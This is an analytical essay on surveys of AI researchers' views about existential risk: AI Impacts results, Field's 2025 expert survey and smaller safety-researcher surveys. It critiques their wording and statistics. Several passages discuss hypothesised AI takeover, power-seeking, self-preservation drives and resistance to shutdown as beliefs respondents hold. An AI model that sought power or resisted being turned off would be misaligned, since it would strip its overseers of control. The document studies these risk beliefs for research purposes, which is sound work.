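Theoretical arguments about technology have often led to wrong predictions. The concerned participants knew that many people had predicted huge social changes from technologies that turned out to be relatively unimportant. Blake's example was Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. The example is awkward because programmers fixed a lot of software beforehand, so the warnings may have helped prevent the damage.

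Blake had a better argument in a paper that the participants read. Researchers can usually check a theory by observation or with mathematics that captures the problem, but according to the paper, neither was available for AI risk. That was in 2023, when there was less behaviour from capable AI systems to observe. Observation can test some steps of the argument, such as whether a system seeks power or deceives people, long before it can test the last step.

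The concerned group mainly objects that no comparison class fits. Earlier technologies did not make plans of their own, and humanity has never shared the planet with a more intelligent species. Wesley thought reference classes were less useful here than in ordinary forecasting, and preferred to argue about the details of AI. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which gives this objection some support. But the lack of a good comparison doesn't make a theoretical argument reliable, and it removes one way of checking the argument.

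The other doubt is whether skill at short-range forecasting extends to forecasts that run to 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. In one project comparing superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. The time from the 2023 study to 2100 is about 130 times as long.

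They also cite work by Philip Tetlock and others on forecasts of slow-changing features of world politics. On some types of question, experts beat a simple extrapolation of base rates even over 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two years or less. This suggests that subject knowledge can improve on a base rate over decades. The result gives less reason to trust a long theoretical argument about a new kind of agent, because world politics has a history that experts can learn from.

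The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the 2022 tournament to see whether people who were accurate about events up to 2024 are also accurate about events up to 2030 and 2050. The longest comparison will cover only 28 years.

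## Surveys of AI authors and safety researchers: alignment difficulty and takeoff speed

The 2023 collaboration had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed. The AI Impacts surveys reach thousands of working AI researchers and ask about most of the same disputes: how hard alignment is, when AI will reach human level, how fast it would improve after that, and whether it will lead to extinction.

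AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI research venues to take its survey. It ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 participants, 15% of those with working email addresses. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the 2024 round and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed the answers of 1,580. It published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws names from.

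This sample has an advantage over surveys of people who work on AI safety for studying beliefs, because it should include many people who think the danger is remote as well as some who think it is close. The invitation doesn't mention risk, and according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest.

### How hard alignment is

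In 2023 AI Impacts showed some survey respondents a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 54% of those asked called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

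Most AI researchers think alignment is hard, yet the median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment that year was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. These views are compatible because a problem can be harder than the rest of AI and still be solved in time, and people might survive the damage if it isn't. Carlsmith's premise about alignment is more useful here because it compares safe systems with unsafe ones, rather than alignment with other problems in AI.

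The published percentages also limit how closely the two beliefs can be linked. Of the respondents, 57% called alignment harder than other problems, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance to human-level AI having an extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction. Even if everyone in the second group was also in the first, that would leave 19% of all respondents who call alignment harder but give less than a 10% chance, which is a third of those who call it harder. At the other extreme, the two groups might not overlap at all, since 57% and 38% add up to less than 100%. If we treat each answer as a yes or no, the correlation could be anything from −0.90 to 0.68, so we can't tell from the totals alone whether people who think alignment is hard are more or less worried.

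AI Impacts asked another question that comes closer to instrumental convergence. About 650 people estimated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Large majorities expected systems that find unexpected ways to achieve goals (82%) and that often surprise people (69%). "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance. Many AI researchers apparently expect systems that are hard to predict without expecting them to seek power, which may be one reason so many who find alignment hard give modest estimates of catastrophe.

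In the fourth survey, 46% thought a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 83% for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes. Portfolio also describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in any answer. A person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about something that seems almost certain.

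### How fast AI improves after reaching human level

The surveys define "high-level machine intelligence", called human-level AI below, as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then ask about the argument for an intelligence explosion. It holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, it will speed up improvements in technology, including AI itself, and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The table gives the median answers.

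| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | People asked in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% | 299 |
| Explosive progress 2 years after human-level AI | 20% | 20% | 20% | 298 |
| Explosive progress 30 years after | 80% | 80% | 80% | 297 |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after | 10% | 10% | 10% | 281 |
| AI vastly better than humans 30 years after | 50% | 60% | 60% | 282 |

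The typical AI researcher expects a slow takeoff but thinks a fast one is quite possible, though answers vary widely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 12% of respondents thought the argument for a fast takeoff was quite likely to be correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. These answers show no sign of two separate camps, whereas in the 2023 collaboration the skeptics and the concerned did not overlap at all on whether the economy would ever grow by 15% in a year. The sample of AI researchers is therefore a better place to look for a link between takeoff speed and catastrophe estimates, because any correlation would be less likely to come from a difference between two groups chosen in advance.

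Expecting a fast takeoff can also lead to either hope or worry, because rapid improvement would bring cures and wealth sooner but leave less time to correct a misaligned system. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. People who expect AI to change the world drastically could therefore give high estimates for both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, as the concerned group did in 2023.

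### Earlier dates and the estimate of extinction

Expected dates have changed much more than expected takeoff speed. The next table shows both alongside answers to the general extinction question, which has no deadline and also covers permanent disempowerment.

| Survey | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even chance that AI can do all tasks | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that AI can do all occupations | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
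| Extinction or disempowerment, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, median | 5% | 5% | 10% |

If expecting AI sooner strongly raised people's estimates of catastrophe, the largest rise should have come between 2022 and 2023, when researchers' forecast date for AI that can do all tasks moved 13 years closer. But the mean answer to the extinction question rose by only half a percentage point, and the median did not change. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so the true change in the mean could have been anywhere from a fall of about three points to a rise of about four. The question about long-run effects had far more respondents in both years, and the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

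The median then doubled in 2024, while the date moved by only five years. The doubling exaggerates the change in opinion. Many people choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can move from one to the other when a few people in a hundred change their answers. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, already gave at least 10%. The mean, which doesn't jump in this way, rose by about two percentage points.

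Each survey used a new sample, so these figures cannot show whether the people who changed their dates also changed their estimates. The 2023 survey also drew on six venues, up from two in 2022, although respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest. The comparison still rules out a strong, uniform effect of dates on estimates, unless something else pushed the estimates down in the same year.

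A comparison between regions gives mixed support for a link between expecting human-level AI sooner and giving higher risk estimates. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than the others, and their median estimate of extinction or disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. But when asked about long-run effects, their median for an extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as everyone else's, and their median for an extremely good outcome was 15%, compared with 10% for North Americans. Training, language and local debate also differ between regions, and any of them could affect answers about both timing and risk.

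Researchers' forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have not led them to agree on what should be done, either. In the fourth survey, 34% said faster global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose slower progress and 29% chose the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results don't measure how far opinion has moved.

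### The effect of question wording

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different wordings of its questions, so a difference in answers that is too large for chance must come from the wording. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for human-level AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, while the other half estimated the chance that it would exist after a fixed number of years. The first group's answers put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. That difference is larger than the change in forecasts between 2016 and 2023.

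Asking about occupations instead of tasks made the predicted date 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in 2024. This is strange, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. Respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before answering about all occupations, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.

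Three versions of the extinction question gave these results in 2023:

| Question asks about extinction or disempowerment from | Mean | Median | People asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 16.2% | 5% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 19.4% | 10% | 661 |
| Future AI advances within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% | 655 |

The second version should get lower answers than the other version without a deadline, because any catastrophe from losing control of AI is also a catastrophe from AI advances. Instead, its mean is about three points higher, a gap that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. Rating a specific event as more likely than a broader one that includes it is called the conjunction fallacy. Mentioning loss of control probably makes some people think of a way disaster could happen that they would not otherwise have considered.

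Unlike the correlations, this comparison gives a little evidence about causes, because AI Impacts randomly chose which third of the people answering these two versions saw the one that mentioned losing control. Their average estimate was three points higher than that of the other two thirds. That is a small difference, since the standard deviation of people's answers is 23 to 26 points. Most of the gap between a researcher who says 1% and one who says 50% comes from something other than whether the question mentioned losing control.

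The 100-year limit made little difference, and the 1.8-point gap between the first and third versions could be due to chance. AI researchers apparently think most of the danger falls within this century. By contrast, the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration thought the next century would be more dangerous than this one.

The format of a question affects the estimates more than its deadline does. For the question about long-run effects, respondents had to assume that human-level AI would exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. That assumption should raise the estimate of catastrophe, if it has any effect, but the mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the general extinction question. Respondents may have given the worst outcome a lower probability because they also had to assign probabilities to four others.

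### Linking the answers of one person

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares catastrophe estimates by region, employer and how much thought respondents had given the subject, but not by their answers on alignment or takeoff. On the extinction questions, academics and people in industry had the same median, 5%. The median was 9% among those who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought little about them. Thinking about the subject may raise people's estimates, or people who are already worried may think about it more.

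A more striking figure from the same comparison is probably an error. It puts the share of people who gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance at 71% among those who had thought a lot and 34% among those who had thought little. But the median answer of those who had thought a lot is given as 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The 71% and 34% figures would also mean that hardly anyone who had thought a moderate amount gave a high estimate, because the other two groups would already account for almost everyone who did.

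Individual answers would allow a much better test. AI Impacts (2024) published a report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse the timeline forecasts, and there is a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with open-source code. But beliefs are hard to link with estimates because most respondents saw only some of the questions. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents.

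The survey made these random choices independently, so if *a* of its *N* respondents answered one question and *b* answered another, about *ab*/*N* answered both. In 2023, 2,637 of the 2,778 respondents answered one of the three extinction questions. The table shows how many of them should also have answered each question about beliefs, with the 95% margin of error around a correlation of zero.

| Belief | People asked | Also answered an extinction question | Margin of error |
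| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When human-level AI will be feasible | 1,714 | about 1,630 | ±0.05 |
| Whether AI in 2043 will seek power | about 650 | about 620 | ±0.08 |
| Whether the intelligence explosion argument is right | 299 | about 280 | ±0.12 |

The people who answered both questions are a random subset of the respondents, so the correlation among them is a fair estimate of the correlation among all respondents. With 1,630 people, a correlation between dates and estimates as strong as the −0.25 among the 59 AI safety leaders would be unmistakable.

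An analyst would first have to account for question wording. Two people with identical expectations could give dates 17 years apart because they saw different versions of the question, so mixing the versions would make any real correlation look weaker. Comparing people only with others who saw the same version solves this but makes the groups smaller.

Only about 175 people would have answered the questions on dates, the intelligence explosion argument and extinction, so it would be difficult to tell whether takeoff speed matters among people who expect human-level AI around the same date. Because each person saw only one of the three kinds of question about an intelligence explosion, nobody can check whether those who accept the argument also expect explosive progress within two years. The random split doesn't make the correlations causal, because it determined which questions people saw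 and not what they believed.

### Safety researchers who fear different disasters

A single estimate also doesn't show what kind of disaster the person giving it has in mind. Two 2021 surveys asked people who worked on AI risk about this.

Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were about 20% and 30%, and individual answers covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. These medians are much higher than the AI authors' medians, but the outcome is broader than extinction or disempowerment, and people who think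 the danger is small seldom take up this work.

Two people can give the same answer to the second question, and so agree on how likely misaligned AI is to ruin the future, but disagree about whether more technical research would prevent it. One might think that more research would remove almost all of the danger. The other, who gives a much lower answer to the first question, thinks AI could fail to do what people want even if there were plenty of technical research, perhaps because companies would ignore the results.

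Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance in the same year, and 75 of the 135 they invited took part. They asked people to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios was responsible. The scenarios were a single superintelligent system taking control, many AI systems seeking influence until people can no longer correct them, AI gradually steering society toward goals that are easy to measure but are not what people value, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse of AI. The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and many had little confidence in their own answers.

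Because everyone assumed a catastrophe, these answers don't depend on how likely a person thinks it is. Suppose two people both estimate the risk at 20%. One attributes 15 of those percentage points to a superintelligent system taking control, and the other attributes 15 to war. Proof that such a system would stay under control would cut the first person's estimate to about 5%, but the second person's might hardly change.

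People who have worked at the AI companies also disagree about the danger. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which the nonprofit Palisade Research released in 2026. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Irving thinks companies exaggerate the coordination problem, since any of them could stop on its own. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic, thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Palisade found the twelve through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

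A survey could find only a weak correlation between how hard respondents think alignment is and how likely they think catastrophe is, even if beliefs about alignment strongly affect some respondents' estimates. Those who mainly fear war or misuse could give high estimates while thinking alignment is easy. It would be fairer to ask respondents which disaster they expect, then measure the correlation separately among those who fear loss of control.

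## The 2025 survey of 111 AI experts: safety concepts and concern

AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers for catastrophe estimates but has published little about how individuals' answers to different questions are related. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* is a much smaller survey, but it reports correlations between individuals' beliefs. Field concluded that the experts least worried about AI were the least familiar with AI safety concepts. If unfamiliarity explains their lack of worry, having everyone read the same material might reduce the disagreement.

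### Who answered, and what they rated

Field emailed about 1,090 people and estimates that 10% replied. Most of those he invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also invited around 100 PhD students and roughly 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. Most of the AI safety researchers who replied came from the Cambridge fellowship through which he conducted the survey. 111 people took part, and 87 reached the last third of the questions.

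Participants first said how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short passage and rated the statements again. Field based the statements on 42 interviews that Vael Gates had conducted with AI researchers, and used the language model Claude to pick out the main objections to worrying about AI. The table gives the first ratings for seven of the nine statements. The other two concerned the welfare of AI systems and whether existing methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

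| Statement | Share who agree | Average, everyone | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
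| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Probably only seven safety researchers rated the statements, because their averages in the table are all rounded multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7). The same reasoning gives 14 people in industry, 55 academics and a total of about 83. One of Field's charts lists ten safety researchers, but it also shows them split 25% to 75% on when the world should build AGI, which is impossible with ten people. Eight would fit, and the percentages for all the career groups fit a total of 86 people rather than 111.

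### "Overstated" is not a probability

Despite the survey's title, no respondent estimated the probability of catastrophe. The closest substitute is whether they agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, but that answer depends on what they have heard other people claim. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might agree because they keep reading warnings of near-certain doom, while a colleague who puts it at 2% might disagree because nobody in their department mentions the subject.

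At least 20% of participants agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them, since 43% agreed with the first statement and 77% with the second.

The statement also doesn't specify the type of catastrophe. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one participant named the idea that the risk "stems from rogue AI", and pointed instead to harms that build up slowly, such as fake news and rising inequality. Another was more worried about corporations using AI unethically. People with these views could deny that the risks are overstated and still expect AI to stay under human control.

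### The tool view and the agent view

Field describes two worldviews. In the "controllable tool" view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off, and catastrophic risks are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People who held the tool view tended to want AGI built sooner.

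To find these views, Field drew a network with ten points, one for each statement and one for when the person wanted AGI built. He connected two points if their correlation was at least 0.25 in either direction and had a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation that strong less than one time in twenty. With about 83 people, chance alone would connect roughly one of the 45 possible pairs, so most links in a well-connected network are probably real. They can still be weak, because a correlation of 0.25 is enough to draw one.

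The network groups statements rather than experts, so it doesn't show that the experts fall into two camps. A smooth range of opinion about AI would produce the same network as two opposed camps. Similarly, pupils with higher marks in maths tend to have higher marks in physics, but most pupils are somewhere in the middle rather than in separate groups of scientists and non-scientists.

Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and sorted the scientists, rather than statements, into groups with similar views of AI's risks and benefits. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, while 20.6% were positive and 9.5% were sceptical. Their questions covered AI's risks in general, so the groups needn't match Field's two views, but the scientists don't fit well on a single line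 from optimists to pessimists.

The link with wanting AGI sooner is also easy to misread, because Field asked when people *wanted* AGI, while most other surveys ask when they expect it. Participants who wanted it soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Those who never wanted it, probably only six people, gave an average of 1.8. The belief may explain the preference, since anyone who doubts that people could turn off an AGI has a good reason not to want one built.

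### Drives and off switches

Safety researchers and academics disagree much more about whether people could stop AIs than about whether AIs will have goals and drives. Field suggests that some disagreements over AI safety come from different ideas of what artificial intelligence is, but in that case we would expect the two groups to disagree most about goals and drives.

The safety researchers' average rating on self-preservation was only 0.36 points above the academics', about a third of a standard deviation. The gap was about half a standard deviation on whether AIs will be tools without their own goals, and the safety researchers' average was close to the middle of the scale. The gap was much larger, 1.64 points or 1.2 standard deviations, on whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. The seven safety researchers averaged 1.29 on that statement, so none of them can have agreed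 with it, because even one rating of 4 ("agree") would have made the average at least 1.43.

The safety researchers' average on self-preservation comes from seven people, so its margin of error is at least three quarters of a point, and the true gap could be much larger. But the pattern resembles the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises, in which most of the doubt was about takeover. Someone who expects an AI to resist being switched off can still expect humans to stop it from taking over.

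### How many knew the concepts

At least 37% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, not just the 21% given in the survey's abstract. In Field's tables, that 21% covers only those who knew the concept fairly well or well, and another 16% knew a little. The remaining 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so the true figure is above 37% if any of them chose "heard of it". The paper's statement that only 8% had heard of coherent extrapolated volition has the same problem.

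| Concept | Knew it fairly well or well | Had at most heard of it | Academics who had at most heard of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% | 80% |

Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal to build AI that pursues what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

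All respondents knew something about machine-learning algorithms, and nearly all knew something about logistic regression, but 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the formal name for choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Most people in the field do roughly this whenever they train a neural network, so many of the 43% presumably knew the practice without knowing its name. Similarly, some of those who had never heard of instrumental convergence may have known that a machine could have reasons to avoid being switched off.

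The familiarity ratings are also all self-reported. Field did not test respondents on the concepts or include an invented term to catch people who claim familiarity with everything listed.

### Were the unworried experts simply unfamiliar with the concepts?

As Field says, people who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. With 83 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.42 to −0.02, which barely excludes zero.

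Even this weak correlation could come mostly from the seven safety researchers. By the averages in Field's tables, being a safety researcher correlates with the "overstated" answer at about −0.40. If all seven were among the 21% who knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well, being a safety researcher would correlate with knowing the concept at about 0.59. Then, even if knowing it made no difference to opinion among the safety researchers or among the other experts, the correlation across the whole sample would be −0.40 × 0.59, or about −0.24. This calculation treats familiarity as a yes or no. On Field's five-point scale, the result would probably be nearer to −0.2, which is still most of the correlation he found.

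The same thing may have happened with the off switch. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. With 83 respondents, that is about 3 of 20 people and 26 of 63. If the seven safety researchers were all familiar with scalable oversight, removing them leaves 3 of 13, or 23%. The remaining gap of 18 points could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

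Familiarity may still matter among ordinary AI researchers. A correlation for the 55 academics alone would be a much better test, but Field reports correlations only for the whole sample.

His explanation is that skepticism comes from not having read the safety literature. But the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with the machine-learning concepts, so a skeptic could equally argue that alarm comes from not knowing enough about how AI systems are built. The survey gives little support to either explanation.

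### Knowing an idea and accepting it

While 51% of participants agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AIs, only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence. So at least 14% agreed with something close to its conclusion though they had at most heard the name.

Some people know the arguments well and reject them. Garfinkel reviewed Carlsmith's whole report and still doubted its version of instrumental convergence. The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration discussed these arguments at length and remained skeptical.

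*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophy paper, examines informal and mathematical versions of the argument that advanced AI would be dangerously hard to turn off, and asks whether they strengthen the case for existential risk. It concludes that a clearer understanding of the problem could cast doubt on the traditional arguments. But it also finds that some technical solutions carry a high "safety tax", meaning they make the system perform much worse. Its author would score very high on familiarity in a survey like Field's, but that score would be a poor guide to how worried the author is.

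### What familiarity might have to do with concern

Even if the correlation between familiarity and concern is real and not just a difference between careers, causation could run in either direction. Learning the concepts could make people worried, because the arguments are convincing or because people hear them mainly from those who believe them. But people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety, so concern could lead to familiarity. The same ambiguity applies to the higher estimates that AI Impacts found among researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines.

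A survey of the audience at a Nate Soares talk at Harvard in March 2026 provides a rough check. Before the talk, people chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Afterwards, they said how much they had already heard about the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports no significant correlation between that familiarity and their estimates before the talk.

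With 89 people, a true correlation as strong as Field's would have reached statistical significance only slightly more than half the time. The audience was also unusual. Its median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and well-informed people who think the danger is tiny may have had little interest in a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Still, this survey measured something much closer to a catastrophe estimate than Field's did, and it doesn't support the idea that unworried people are mainly uninformed.

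Career choice could explain why familiarity with safety concepts goes with concern, since worried people are drawn to AI safety and then learn its vocabulary. Soares and his co-author Greg Kestin suggest that career choices could also make AI researchers' estimates too low, presumably because people who think AI will destroy the world are less likely to take jobs building it. Both kinds of selection would widen the gap between safety researchers and everyone else, even if reading about instrumental convergence never changed anyone's mind.

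A later study suggests that opinions about AI vary by workplace even among prominent researchers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. In the 2025 survey, however, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated. The two results are compatible because "industry" includes people with very different jobs, from engineers who use machine learning at ordinary firms to researchers at OpenAI. The category is therefore too broad for studying how careers affect opinions about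 AI.

People may also differ in what they assume will happen by default. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* argues that many machine-learning researchers implicitly assume things will turn out fine and that nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence of danger, without being confident that AGI is far off or will go well. Someone with that attitude could learn every concept on Field's list and see no reason to worry. Field draws on Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which takes thought experiments about very advanced systems seriously. People who enjoy the philosophical approach would be more likely both to read about instrumental convergence and to find it persuasive.

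### The history of blaming ignorance

O'Donovan and colleagues point out that social research has found flaws in a common assumption among scientists and policymakers, that people mistrust a technology because they don't understand it. They are writing about the public, but Field explains AI researchers' lack of worry in a similar way, except that here the experts are the ones who need educating.

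In their own survey, from the summer of 2024, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by other misuse at 9.9%, while 4% named alignment and control. One researcher ruled out a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* or Skynet in the *Terminator* films, and worried instead about what people would do with much stupider AI. That researcher had obviously heard of the danger and rejected it. But Field could reply that the researcher had rejected the film version, and he does suggest that public discussion often presents AI safety in cartoonish form.

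O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction, because they think such questions hide how uncertain and varied expert opinion is. Field's statements avoid that problem, but they don't measure anyone's estimate, and neither does an open question about people's greatest worry.

### Skeptics who don't take part

Surveys can also make skeptics look less informed than they are if informed skeptics decline to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take one of the AI Impacts surveys after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Field acknowledges that skeptics may also have been less inclined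 to answer his survey.

Even modest differences in who takes part would matter. Suppose 21% of researchers know instrumental convergence well, and half of them are worried, as are half of the other researchers. If skeptics who know the concept are half as likely as everyone else to take part, two thirds of the respondents who know it will be worried, compared with half of the others. This alone creates a correlation of about 0.12 between knowledge and worry, half the size of the one Field found, even though the two are unrelated in the full population.

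Following the same people over time would help separate the explanations. Researchers could recruit new PhD students in machine learning and ask them each year how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and which safety concepts they know. If learning the concepts makes people worried, students who know more of them should tend to raise their estimates by the next year. If worry makes people read about safety, students with higher estimates should learn more of the concepts over that year. Participants in Field's survey answered everything in one sitting, and no published survey appears to have tracked AI researchers in this way.

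## Doubt that current deep learning methods reach general intelligence

Some experts don't worry about AI because they doubt that current methods will lead to general intelligence, a reason that has little to do with safety concepts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, and one respondent wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" The current approach is deep learning, which means training large neural networks, including today's language models, on huge amounts of data.

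This doubt supports a low estimate of catastrophe. If present methods stall before they reach general intelligence, someone will have to invent better ones, which could take decades. On this view, no AI will be able to overpower humanity until then, so a catastrophe by any given date is less likely.

But better methods might arrive in time, and a person who expects powerful AI soon may still think people can control it. Suppose two people agree that if present methods fail, new ones have an even chance of producing general AI by 2060. One gives present methods a 20% chance of producing it by then, so their total estimate is 20% + 80% × 50% = 60%. The other gives present methods an 80% chance, for a total of 90%. The table shows their catastrophe estimates under two views of how dangerous general AI would be. All the numbers are invented.

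| Person (invented) | General AI by 2060 | Estimate if general AI has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe | Estimate if it has a 20% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubts present methods | 60% | 0.6% | 12% |
| Trusts present methods | 90% | 0.9% | 18% |

Changing a person's view of present methods multiplies the estimate by 1.5, compared with 20 for changing their view of the danger. Doubt about present methods affects the estimate more when the person also thinks new methods are far off. If both people gave new methods only a 5% chance, their figures for general AI would be 24% and 81%, which is still only a 3.4-fold difference.

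A later deadline weakens the argument further, because it gives researchers more time to develop new methods. Even the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100.

### What Field's survey can show

Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. As the argument predicts, safety researchers, the most worried group, agreed most strongly. They averaged 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry.

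The other two groups fit this pattern less well. People in industry were slightly more doubtful about present methods than academics were, but slightly less inclined to say that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Only about 14 people were from industry, so either difference could easily be due to chance.

A correlation across individuals would be more useful, but Field's paper gives full sets of correlations for only two of the nine statements, and neither set includes the correlation between faith in existing methods and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. The key to his network of the strongest correlations also omits the statement about existing methods. That doesn't prove the correlation is weak, because the key also omits the statement that AGI is too far away, which correlates at 0.33 with the belief that risks are overstated.

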